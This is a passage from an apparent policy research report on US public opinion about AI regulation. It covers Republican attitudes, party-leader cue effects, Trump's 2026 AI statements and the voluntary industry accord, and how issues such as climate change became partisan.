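Navigator Research let people choose up to three bodies they would trust most to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organization each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the options. These figures are for Americans of all parties.

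The appeal of outside experts is consistent with what Republicans told ARI about audits. But experts outside government can't fine a company or stop a release unless a law gives them that power or tells officials to act on their findings. Skeptics who want experts to judge AI models may not have thought about who would enforce those judgments. When the AI Policy Institute offered only government-led and company-led standards, 14% of Republicans were unsure, and some of the 61% who chose government might have preferred a third body.

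A new AI agency gets much more support when people don't have to compare it with other options. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds strongly favored one, but only a third of Navigator's respondents put an agency among their three choices.

Many people have no particular AI regulator in mind. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in spring 2025, and 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any institution. Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked a partnership, either between government and business or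 between several countries. Private firms and the US government each got moderate support. Operating an AI system is different from regulating one, so this is only indirect evidence about which regulators people would trust.

Republican views of international oversight depend heavily on wording. Balara reported that six in ten Republicans told Fox News in May that the United States should act independently on AI regulation instead of coordinating with other countries. Gallup found that only 19% of Republicans preferred working alone when the alternatives were working with a large or a small group of allies. Gallup's question was about developing AI, which may also matter, but "allies" is a friendlier term than "other countries".

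### Why specific tools outpoll "more regulation"

Republican support for outside audits in ARI's poll was 24 points higher than for "more regulation" in Navigator's. Skeptics may prefer limited tools, as the conservatives in the Engagious dial tests did. An audit has a specific subject and an end, and a private firm can do it, whereas "more regulation" is vague and clashes with many skeptics' symbolic ideology.

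The rival explanation is that specific questions get more support because they leave out the costs. Among the questions in the table that offered an opposing case or a rival option, the most popular tool was 11 points ahead of "more regulation", and federal standards were level with it. These omissions could therefore account for more than half of the 24-point gap, although the comparison mixes pollsters and tools. Even the opposing cases were mild, mentioning slower innovation and bureaucracy but no tax, price or delay that the respondent would bear.

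Missing details can also hide disagreement. The off-switch question did not specify who would control the switch. One Republican may have pictured a company engineer and another a federal official, and a bill could not satisfy both.

But hidden costs can't explain why so many Republicans abandoned the ban, because the pollster gave no costs for either the ban or the safeguards. Support for blocking data centers fell in the same way. Among Republicans, 49% would keep new ones out of their community if the alternative was data centers without AI rules, but only 29% would if the alternative included safeguards. People often choose the milder of two options, so this shift may have little to do with AI in particular, but it is consistent with a preference for limited tools. In the University of Maryland survey, support for specific proposals also persisted despite counterarguments.

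A survey experiment could separate the explanations by asking some people about audits and others about "more regulation", and telling half of each group the policy's cost. If the gap in support closed among those told the cost, skeptics' apparent preference for limited tools would be mostly a product of how the questions were asked.

### Lawsuits in place of an agency

Regulation skeptics' principles give them reasons both to support and to oppose legal liability for AI harms. A company that must pay for the harm its AI does has a reason to test the system carefully, and no official needs to approve the product first. But liability relies on judges, juries and lawyers, and American conservatives have complained for decades about excessive lawsuits.

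There is little polling on whether regulation skeptics support liability for AI companies. AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* found that 73% of voters would hold AI companies liable for harm from their technology, but that figure covers voters of all parties. In the institute's June 2026 survey, only 9% of Republicans chose a system in which users alone were responsible for illegal uses of AI. That option also ruled out any regulation of the companies, so its unpopularity doesn't prove that Republicans want lawsuits against them.

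The whistleblower question is better evidence because 70% of Republicans supported the bill even when told it could expose companies to costly legal disputes. However, protecting employees from retaliation is a modest measure, and support for it might not predict views on letting anyone who suffers harm sue for damages.

Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2026), a poll for a group that campaigns against large technology companies, shows how a sponsor can word a question to make accountability easy to support. The question described Meta and Google burying research on harm to children, then asked whether the companies should be held accountable for what a trial had revealed. Few people would say no, and those who say yes may mean damages, a new law or just a public apology.

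The distrust model helps show where liability might be enough. If the harm from a dishonest business were smaller than the value a good business could produce, people in the model could do better by charging owners a fee equal to the harm than by banning entry. Liability works much like that fee, except that the company pays afterward. Liability suits cases where an AI tool wrongly rejects an insurance claim, since a court can put a price on the loss and the company can pay it. But Aghion and colleagues found that countries with less trust also have more formal court procedures, so a skeptic who doubts officials may not have much more faith in judges.

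Liability is a weak safeguard against catastrophe. A company whose model helped someone release a biological weapon could owe far more than it owns, and bankruptcy limits how much it can lose. Skeptics who fear that kind of harm have a reason to accept testing models before release, even if they would rather leave everything else to the courts.

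## How far voters follow party leaders

In May 2026 the White House was considering a plan to test advanced AI models before their release. By mid-September President Trump was calling warnings about AI a "hoax", and on September 29 he and a group of AI companies signed voluntary commitments. Polls taken during those months repeatedly found that most Republicans supported AI oversight. Republican voters may hold that view whatever Trump says, or only because his objections hadn't reached them or because enough other Republican leaders shared their worries.

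### Cues, arguments and leaders who follow

An elite cue, such as a statement by a party leader, influences voters because of who gives it. A voter who opposes a testing bill because Trump opposes it has followed a cue, even if she knows nothing else about the bill. If she opposes it because she is convinced that testing would let China overtake the United States, she has responded to an argument that might have convinced her even if it came from a stranger. A president's speech usually contains both cues and arguments, so researchers have to separate their effects.

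In a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, Toscano and Stone asked voters about statements on AI by five well-known people without revealing who had made them. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Republican senator Josh Hawley's warning that AI works against working people. Only 35% agreed with David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, that the country should clear away red tape so that its companies win, and 21% disagreed. These figures measure the appeal of the arguments, but to measure the effect of the speakers' names, the researchers would have had to show the names to a random half of the sample.

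Arguments can change views on AI rules without any help from a party leader. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment that varied whether 2,142 Americans read about good or bad effects of AI on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation.

Party leaders also adjust their positions to match the polls, so they may agree with supporters they never influenced. A single survey can't show who changed position. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of Germany and the United States, found that supporters of the German Greens and of the Democratic Party were more likely than other parties' supporters to want AI systems moderated, for instance for safety or bias. The study interprets this as a sign that party leaders shape opinion, because the pattern matches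 what those leaders say. But people who already want AI moderated may be drawn to the Greens.

### Zaller's model

Most research on cues builds on John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller, a political scientist, divided opinion change into two steps. A person has to receive a message, which means hearing and understanding it, and then has to accept it. The chance that the message changes her opinion is therefore

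P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received)

Attention to politics makes voters more likely to receive a party leader's message but less likely to accept it, because people who follow politics closely know more and can better see when a message conflicts with what they already believe. People who ignore politics would be easy to convince, but few messages reach them.

Suppose Trump tells Republicans that the warnings about AI are a hoax. This table covers only Republicans who currently want the government to require safety tests, and all its numbers are invented.

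| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it, once received | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 20% | 18% |

The middle group changes most because its members follow enough news to hear Trump but not enough to know the arguments against his position. Nearly all of the most attentive Republicans hear him, but they also know that several Republican senators disagree and that the heads of AI companies have warned about AI. If the three groups are the same size, about 19% of these Republicans drop their support for testing.

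The result depends heavily on whether the party's leaders agree. If no prominent Republican contradicted Trump, the most attentive voters might accept his message 70% of the time instead of 20%. Then 63% of them would change their minds, and they would become the group that moved most, because they are the most likely to know the party line.

In this model, survey experiments on cues can also give a misleading impression of real politics, because researchers show everyone the message and nearly 100% receive it. With the invented numbers in the table, an experiment would change the minds of 53% of these Republicans, compared with 19% in ordinary life. Most of the difference comes from inattentive people, 80% of whom would change their minds in the experiment and 8% in ordinary life.

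### Evidence that voters follow

Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used panel surveys, which interview the same people several times, to test whether voters choose politicians who share their policy views or adopt the views of politicians they already support. One case was the 2000 presidential campaign, when George W. Bush and Al Gore argued over letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. As they argued, voters' opinions of the idea lined up more closely with their choice of candidate. The interviews showed that people who learned the candidates' positions mostly adopted their own candidate's position rather than switching candidates.

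Lenz found this order of events in most of the policy disputes he studied, though his evidence is a pattern across cases, not a single effect size. But he also found that voters do judge politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy. Republicans might therefore accept Trump's view of an AI testing bill but still blame him if an AI system caused a disaster.

Because Trump has at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could test whether his supporters follow him or their ideology. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), they asked Americans about ten policies, including the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers. They randomly assigned people to hear that Trump supported the liberal position, that he supported the conservative one, or nothing about him. Republicans who heard that Trump took the liberal side were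 about 15 percentage points more likely to take it too. People who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, admirers of Trump and self-described conservatives were the most likely to follow him in either direction.

The last of those groups is important here because many regulation skeptics call themselves conservative. If that label mostly expresses loyalty to a party, their dislike of regulation should give way when the party's leader asks for some. Their support for AI rules should also be easy to lose.

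Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a newer experiment by POLITICO and the polling company Public First. It found that the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 more a month in taxes for a bill he endorsed. On some measures, his endorsement had more than double the effect of one from Republican lawmakers. Trump's opponents were willing to give up roughly $33 a month in savings to resist him. The experiment didn't cover AI, and agreeing to a hypothetical tax is easier than paying it, but the comparison with lawmakers suggests that a senator who contradicts Trump doesn't fully offset his influence.

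Voters also respond to endorsements from the other party's leaders. Mann, Gronke and Adona (2020) studied automatic voter registration, which both Republican and Democratic states had adopted with little partisan argument. In a 2018 survey experiment, Republicans and independents who were told that Democratic leaders endorsed the policy expected it to make elections less fair and legitimate. Republicans who favor AI testing today may not have considered who else favors it.

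### Evidence that content matters

The political scientist John Bullock (not the Bullock of the AIMS survey) thought that many experiments exaggerate the power of party cues because they tell people almost nothing about the policy. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), he reported two experiments in which people read fairly detailed news stories about proposed changes to government health care for the poor. He varied what the proposal would do and which party's legislators backed it. People's attitudes responded at least as much to the policy's content as to the party cue, and the cue did not make them think less about the content.

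Bullock acknowledged that the participants in his study had more information than most voters get. A Republican who hears the phrase "AI safety testing" in a poll is more like the participants in Barber and Pope's experiment, who were given a short policy description and sometimes Trump's name.

Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand ran a much larger test in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). They tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence, covering 24 policy issues, on 4,531 American partisans, for a total of 22,499 observations. Some people read a message that argued against the position of their own party's leader, either Trump or Joe Biden, and some also learned where the leader stood. Learning the leader's position influenced people's attitudes, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments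 worked about as well on people who knew that their leader disagreed as on people who didn't, so the two influences seemed to add together.

If that holds for AI, a Trump statement against regulation would lower Republican support for it, but Republicans would still respond to reasons for regulating. In a hypothetical case where news of a rogue AI system raises their support by five points and Trump's opposition lowers it by ten, support would fall by five. If party loyalty made them ignore the news, support would fall by ten.

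These studies are more compatible than their titles make them seem. Leaders move their supporters' opinions, by up to 15 points when the supporters know little else. Detailed information also moves opinions, and the two effects coexist. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinion on immigration, summarizes earlier research finding that leaders' cues work better on complex issues, among people who know or care little about politics, and when people think the leader's beliefs resemble their own. AI is complex and few voters follow AI policy, so Republicans should be open to cues about it. But when Trump opposed regulation in September, he contradicted what most of them believed.

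### What Trump said about AI

The White House initially opposed AI regulation, arguing in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that rules would stop the United States from dominating AI. Late that year, after Republican leaders had failed to get preemption of state AI laws through Congress, Trump signed an executive order directing two officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

In the spring of 2026, Trump and his circle began sending mixed signals. Trump said on Fox News that there should be some safeguards on advanced AI, and officials announced that he was considering a plan for government testing of advanced systems for national security risks before release. ARI's May poll of 750 Republicans included quotes from two members of his circle on opposite sides. Sacks, by then Trump's former AI czar, wanted to "let the private sector cook", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent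 promised to "make sure that things stay safe". On June 2, Trump signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary.

On September 13, speaking in Ireland, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising AI dangers that he said wouldn't happen, according to Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*. He then called the concerns a hoax on social media and argued that regulation would put American developers at a disadvantage to China, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). On September 19 he repeated the hoax claim, added the campaign against data centers to his list of Democratic hoaxes, and promised an "AI Force" and a new AI czar, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*.

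Many Republican officials publicly disagreed with Trump. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) cites a report by the news channel MS NOW that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers took the risks seriously. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said it was "not a hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by narrowing his claim, saying Trump was dismissing only the idea that everyone would be dead in ten years.

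Ten days after the second round of hoax posts, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The administration is due to have minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by January 31, 2027.

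### Republican opinion at each step

Few pollsters asked the same question before and after any of these steps, and fewer published separate results for Republicans. The table lists Trump's steps beside the closest comparisons, most of which come from the trends described earlier.

| Step by Trump | Pollster and answer counted | Before | After | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May plan and June 2 order | Annenberg: government has done too little to regulate AI | 53% (Feb–Mar) | 58% (Jun–Jul) | Republicans |
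| "Hoax" remarks | Rasmussen: government needs to regulate AI | 61% (March) | 64% (published Sept 22) | Likely voters |
| Accord of September 29 | Navigator: more regulation | 60% (Dec 2025) | 66% (October) | Americans |
| Accord of September 29 | Navigator: favorable view of AI | 42% (September) | 46% (Oct 1–5) | Americans |

Only the Annenberg comparison is limited to Republicans. During the period it covers, Trump first moved toward testing and then settled on a voluntary version, so it isn't obvious which way his supporters would have moved if they were following him. Rasmussen's and Navigator's figures include Democrats, who had no reason to follow Trump and may have moved away from him. The December deadlines came too late to affect any of these polls.

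In ARI's May poll, 77% of Republicans supported the testing plan that Trump was considering, and 89% agreed with his remark about safeguards. Bessent's promise of safety beat Sacks's slogan by 71% to 12%. The first two questions named Trump, so Republicans could have been following him when they answered. But a question about independent audits drew similar support without mentioning him, so his name doesn't seem to have been necessary for that level of support.

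Eight days after Trump chose voluntary review in his June 2 order, most Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred required review. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to support government testing of the most capable models for national security, by 65% to 56%. That gap is consistent with Republicans following Trump, who had floated such testing in May. But Republicans also led Democrats in support for export controls (72% to 61%) and cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% to 65%), so the words "national security" may instead explain the gap on testing.

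### The poll taken during the "hoax" week

The most useful test of Trump's influence is *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters from September 15 and 16, which also supplied the earlier figure that 73% of Republicans put safety before innovation. The published document names no sponsor. Its description of the method is close to that in AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which also has an online sample of 1,007 likely voters drawn from web panels, weighted by almost the same traits and checked for attention. This is a reason to suspect that the institute, which campaigns for regulation, was behind the poll, but it isn't proof, because several pollsters may use the same supplier and template.

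The poll asked voters what they put first and also what they thought Trump put first.

| Question | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do you prioritize? | Safety | 73% | 80% | 77% |
| | Innovation | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| What does Trump prioritize? | Safety | 28% | 3% | 9% |
| | Innovation | 42% | 63% | 60% |
| | Not sure | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| Trump's handling of AI policy | Approve | 40% | 4% | 15% |
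| | Disapprove | 18% | 86% | 50% |
| | Not sure | 42% | 10% | 36% |

In Zaller's terms, the second question measures reception. Approval of a leader doesn't turn into agreement on an issue when supporters don't know his position, and only 42% of Republicans thought that Trump put innovation first, during a week in which he was attacking AI warnings. Another 28% thought he put safety first. Some of them may have remembered his support for safeguards in May, and others probably assumed that a president they like agrees with them. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance overall, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and most of the rest had no opinion.

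Comparing the answers to the two questions limits how many Republicans could have been following Trump. If 42% thought he put innovation first and only 18% put it first themselves, at least 24% of all Republicans knew his priority and did not share it. That is at least 57% of those who knew his priority, so most of them disagreed with him, at least that week. The true share is higher if some Republicans who chose innovation had not noticed Trump's view.

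Opinion can take longer than a week to move, though. Johnson was already defending the hoax remark on September 15, the day the poll began, so many respondents had at most a couple of days to hear about it. People can also easily choose between "safety or innovation" without a leader's help. A question about a particular bill that Trump had promised to veto would have tested his influence better.

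### Why 2026 is not a clean test

Voters also got AI news from sources other than Trump. The Hugging Face break-in became public in the summer, and in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were calling for the industry to slow down, according to Basu. If Trump's remarks lowered Republican support while those warnings raised it, a poll would show little change even though both had mattered. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that the effects of cues and arguments add together, which makes this cancellation quite likely.

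Trump's own standing was falling too. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reported on September 14 that 57% of Americans thought he had handled AI poorly, up seven points from March. This is one of the few repeated measures available, but the poll came out before the hoax posts had spread. His AI rating may simply have fallen with his overall approval, which AP-NORC (2026) found dropped from 38% to 31% between March and late September. In the September poll that Ortutay and Sanders described, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, close to the 69% who disapproved of his performance as president in AP-NORC's poll.

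Republicans also heard conflicting cues, with Sacks and Bessent disagreeing in May and Trump and his senators disagreeing in September. In Zaller's model, the second disagreement would help attentive Republicans most in resisting Trump's view, because they would know that they could reject it and still be good Republicans. Support that holds up while the party's leaders disagree might not if they united against a bill.

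Many people don't yet connect AI with a party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done better or worse than he has in eight policy areas. AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24%. Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Party leaders' cues work slowly when people don't know which side their party is on.

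Even without these complications, the polls are too small to rule out an effect as large as the research on cues would predict. If Trump's remarks moved the Republicans who received them by 15 points, as in Barber and Pope's experiment, and 42% received them, Republican support for regulation would fall by about six points. A typical national poll includes 300 to 500 Republicans, and with 340 in each of two polls, a change has to reach seven or eight points before it clearly exceeds chance. The polls do rule out a collapse, since CNN, USC and Reuters/Ipsos all found that between 61% and 68% of Republicans wanted more from government after the hoax remarks.

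### Signs that Republicans are listening

Some evidence suggests that Trump has changed how Republicans feel about AI, even if he hasn't changed their views on regulating it. In a Harris Poll in May, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said they had become more positive about AI over the past year, and Axios (2026) suggested that Trump's embrace of AI might be reassuring his party. The Washington Times (2026) reported from the same polling that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. But the gap for Anthropic was only one point, and a general endorsement of AI should have helped Anthropic too. Harris's chief executive, John Gerzema, offered another explanation, the firms' apparent innovation and market dominance.

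Warmer feelings toward AI did not reduce the demand for oversight, at least in Annenberg's surveys. Pollsters who measure only whether people like AI would therefore overstate Trump's influence on voters' policy views.

Trump's supporters also share his main argument. In a September Politico poll, many Americans, and particularly Trump voters, wanted to keep a lead over China and other countries (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). In the same poll, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, and people were split on whether to accept falling behind to reduce that risk. Trump voters may have learned from him to prioritize the lead. They may also have voted for him in 2024 partly because they already saw China as a rival.

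Data centers come closer to a clear test because Trump's position was unmistakable. In August he wrote that communities that oppose them "want to be backwards and poor". UMass Poll then found that Republicans opposed a data center in their own community by 52% to 18%. Among the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 25% were in favor and 42% were against. His most loyal followers were the most supportive group, which fits cue-following, but more of them still disagreed with him than agreed. Voters received conflicting cues in this case too, because Governor Greg Abbott of Texas and other prominent Republicans had criticized the data center companies. Voters can also judge local costs such as electricity bills on their own more easily than the risk from an AI model.

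### The experiment that nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have randomly attached Trump's name to a proposal for AI oversight. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment varied whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, but not which leader backed them. Battiston and colleagues used a fictional politician with no named party.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, listed in a public registry of social science trials, is the closest randomized study to this question. Its researchers planned to run it online between August 21 and November 1, 2026. Participants first report what they expect AI to do. The researchers then randomly assign them to one of three treatments, which vary the identity through which they think about AI's consequences, such as their economic identity. Afterward, participants divide $100 among four organizations and give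 their views on policies about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The registry lists no results. Because the treatments concern how people see themselves rather than what a leader wants, the study won't show whether Republicans follow Trump on AI.

Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by describing a bill that requires outside testing of AI models to Republicans. They would tell a random third that Trump supports it, another third that he opposes it, and the rest nothing about him. If the effect were as large as Barber and Pope's, fewer than 200 people in each group would usually be enough to detect it. Adding a fourth group, who read that Trump opposes the bill but Republican senators support it, would show how much dissent like September's could sway voters. Both descriptions of Trump's position would have to be true. In 2026 he has taken both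 sides on safeguards in general, but perhaps not on legally requiring them.

### Did Trump move toward the voters?

The order of events is at least consistent with Trump following his supporters. Republican majorities for regulating AI go back to 2023, so he can't have created them in 2026. On September 21, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) listed AI, the Iran war and tariffs as issues on which he was at odds with voters. A day later, Rasmussen Reports found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI. Republican senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". The Accord followed within eight days of those reports, five weeks before the midterm elections. Only two weeks earlier, Basu had described Trump as having no interest in talk of AI's risks.

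The kind of oversight he chose also fits. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, and outside audits had more Republican support than any other tool tested in ARI's May poll.

But Trump didn't move as far as the voters wanted. Most Republicans preferred legal requirements, and the Accord is voluntary, like the review in his June order. In effect, he returned to his June position after a few weeks of tougher talk. In November, EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* still described him as favoring limited regulation and company self-policing.

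The companies are another possible explanation. Their leaders had been asking for a slower pace, and Sacks and Johnson had told them to slow down on their own if they were so worried. A voluntary agreement gives the industry a common standard without a law. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) describes a warm White House welcome for AI executives around the time of the signing and notes that they were preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats. They might have seen an agreement with Trump as protection against stricter rules later. The auditor deadlines also came a month after the election, when Trump no longer needed votes that year.

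The Accord had little visible success in winning over voters, if that was its aim. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, most voters said that the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), based on interviews from October 1 to 5, found that a majority disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of registered voters disapproved and 26% approved. Perhaps few people had heard of the Accord, since the first of these polls came within days of it.

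Public opinion was most likely one of several pressures on Trump, and it probably limited what he could say during a campaign more than it determined what he signed. If so, Republican voters were less passive than Lenz's account implies. This doesn't contradict Lenz, since most of his cases involve voters who learn a clear party position and have no prominent dissenters to listen to.

In September, Republicans had no clear signal from Trump on outside audits, but the Accord shows that he supports them if companies volunteer. When the AI Policy Institute polled Republicans in June, 24% preferred voluntary review to required review. If the institute repeats the question and that share has risen well above 24% while Democrats' answers haven't changed, Trump's supporters have probably followed him in preferring voluntary review.

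## How a shared concern becomes a partisan one

Issue polarization, the division of opinion along party lines, can begin long after an issue appears. Americans took about 20 years to divide over climate change. Republican support for AI oversight survived the first weeks of Trump's "hoax" remarks, but the issue could still polarize later.

An issue is polarized when opinion divides along party lines, not merely when people disagree. Suppose half of all Americans want the government to license AI developers. Opinion is evenly split but not polarized if that half includes 50% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats. With 20% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats in favor, the national figure would be about the same, but the issue would be highly partisan.

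Voters can also trust one party more on an issue without being polarized over it, which political scientists call issue ownership. For example, nearly everyone wants clean drinking water, even if more people trust Democrats to provide it. Rasmussen Reports found in September that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI. That could have been because the two parties' voters disagreed about AI, or because some Republicans agreed with Democrats and were unhappy with their own leaders.

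When Annenberg asked whether government had done too little to regulate AI, the gap between the parties was about as wide in the summer as in the spring. The parties differ on this measure, but a stable gap isn't evidence of polarization.

### Four triggers in the state legislatures

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how state legislators handled AI between 2019 and 2022, before most voters had an opinion about it. They identified four things that can turn a new issue into a party dispute:

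- How people define the problem. A bill about racial bias in hiring software revives an old quarrel between the parties, while a bill about secrecy in the same software may not.
- Which policy tool they propose, from a simple notice to a binding rule that an agency enforces.
- Who takes part. Legislators react differently to a civil rights group, an insurance company and a computer science professor.
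- Which existing policy field the issue lands in, such as criminal justice or education. Each field has its own lobbyists, experts and party positions.

Because AI fits into many policy areas, a bill's sponsors can often pick the one where the parties fight least. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping".

Of the 7,355 state legislators emailed a survey in December 2021, 129 replied, from 44 states. Of those, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and 73% chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. Neither answer differed much by party.

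Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how AI should be overseen. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans preferred lighter oversight, and 8% wanted industry to regulate itself. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to. The partisan gap varied with how AI was used. For police use, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but for personalized recommendations on social media the figures were 53% and 48%.

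Only about 2% of the legislators replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a party gap had to reach about 18 points before it clearly exceeded chance. The survey is therefore good evidence of the large party divisions it found, but weak evidence that the parties agreed on any issue.

### Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

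The four laws that Jacobson and colleagues examined illustrate these triggers. In 2019 an Idaho Republican, Representative Chaney, sponsored a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that the software was biased, and an association of defense lawyers called the bill a solution in search of a problem. Chaney then dropped the bias requirement and kept a rule that opened the software's records to the public. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. Companies that insure bail payments had helped write it, because they lose business when courts release defendants without bail.

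A 2019 Illinois law required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. It passed easily with votes from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, even though it included no enforcement and a Republican supporter argued that the burden was minimal.

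In 2021, Colorado's legislature considered a bill on AI in insurance pricing. Supporters defined the problem as discrimination against protected groups. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups backed the bill, while ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two agents opposed it or asked for radical changes. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, the state restricted facial recognition, pausing new purchases by police and public schools. Six academics supported the restriction, and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

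Strictness alone can't explain these votes. Colorado's insurance law had companies test themselves and report the results, without enforcement, and Republicans opposed it as a bloc. The pause on facial recognition was much stricter, yet some Republicans supported it.

Two other explanations fit the four cases about as well as the full list of triggers. One is race, which was central to the insurance bill and the Illinois amendment and one of several concerns in the debate on facial recognition. All three measures lost Republican votes, while Idaho's bill won every vote after Chaney dropped the bias requirement. The other explanation is whom the rules target. Idaho's law and Colorado's facial recognition law limited what government could do with AI, which people who distrust government have an obvious reason to support. When states regulated private companies, the parties split completely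 over Colorado's insurance bill and began to split in Illinois once the state asked for more than notice and consent. Oversight of AI developers also regulates private companies, so the Idaho vote is probably a poor guide to how much support it would get. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, and party conflict may have killed others.

Early agreement may be "pseudo-consensus". A Republican may vote for a notice rule to head off stronger regulation, and a Democrat may vote for the same rule as a first step toward it. They then disagree as soon as the next bill arrives.

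### Climate change

Before the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, Republicans and Democrats held similar beliefs about climate change. In Gallup polls, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried about it "a great deal" grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

Merkley and Stecula (2020) argued in *Party Cues in the News* that Republicans came to doubt climate science mostly in reaction against Democrats, though a common explanation is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks taught them to doubt it. They combined nearly 200 polls taken between 1986 and 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage, and found that Republican skepticism tended to rise after Democratic politicians' messages became more common in the news. In their experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who learned that Democratic politicians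 endorsed climate science became more skeptical of it.

*Unbalanced*, a Breakthrough Institute essay for general readers, reports that between 90% and 100% of Democratic politicians' messages in the news supported climate science or action. Republican messages were mixed, and during George W. Bush's presidency fewer than 20% cast doubt on the science. Hostile messages passed 40% only in Barack Obama's second term. In 2007, the year after his film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, Al Gore appeared in more than half of Fox News Channel's stories on climate change. Three-quarters of Republicans had an unfavorable view of him.

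Climate change had all four triggers, so it is hard to tell which one made the issue partisan. Democrats defined the problem as requiring limits on industry, and the proposed remedies were treaties and emissions rules. The best-known advocate was a former Democratic presidential candidate, and the issue fell under environmental regulation, where the parties already disagreed. Democratic politicians talk about climate change most when they are proposing laws, so Republicans may have been reacting to the laws rather than to the people proposing them. Campbell and Kay's experiment supports this explanation, because Republicans accepted a temperature forecast more readily when the remedy was not regulation. Merkley and Stecula's experiment shows that the messenger matters too, but its participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

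*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) adds a reason to think that new issues are especially vulnerable to becoming partisan. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more likely to doubt global warming, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. People had formed those views from other sources, such as church, long before any politician mentioned the subject. Few Americans have a comparable source for their views on AI.

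### COVID-19 and children's online safety

COVID-19 divided the parties within months. According to Merkley and Stecula's essay, many Republican leaders first dismissed the virus as a hoax or a kind of flu. When the outbreak worsened, they changed their position, and Republican opinion moved with them. The parties' leaders then diverged again, and their voters followed.

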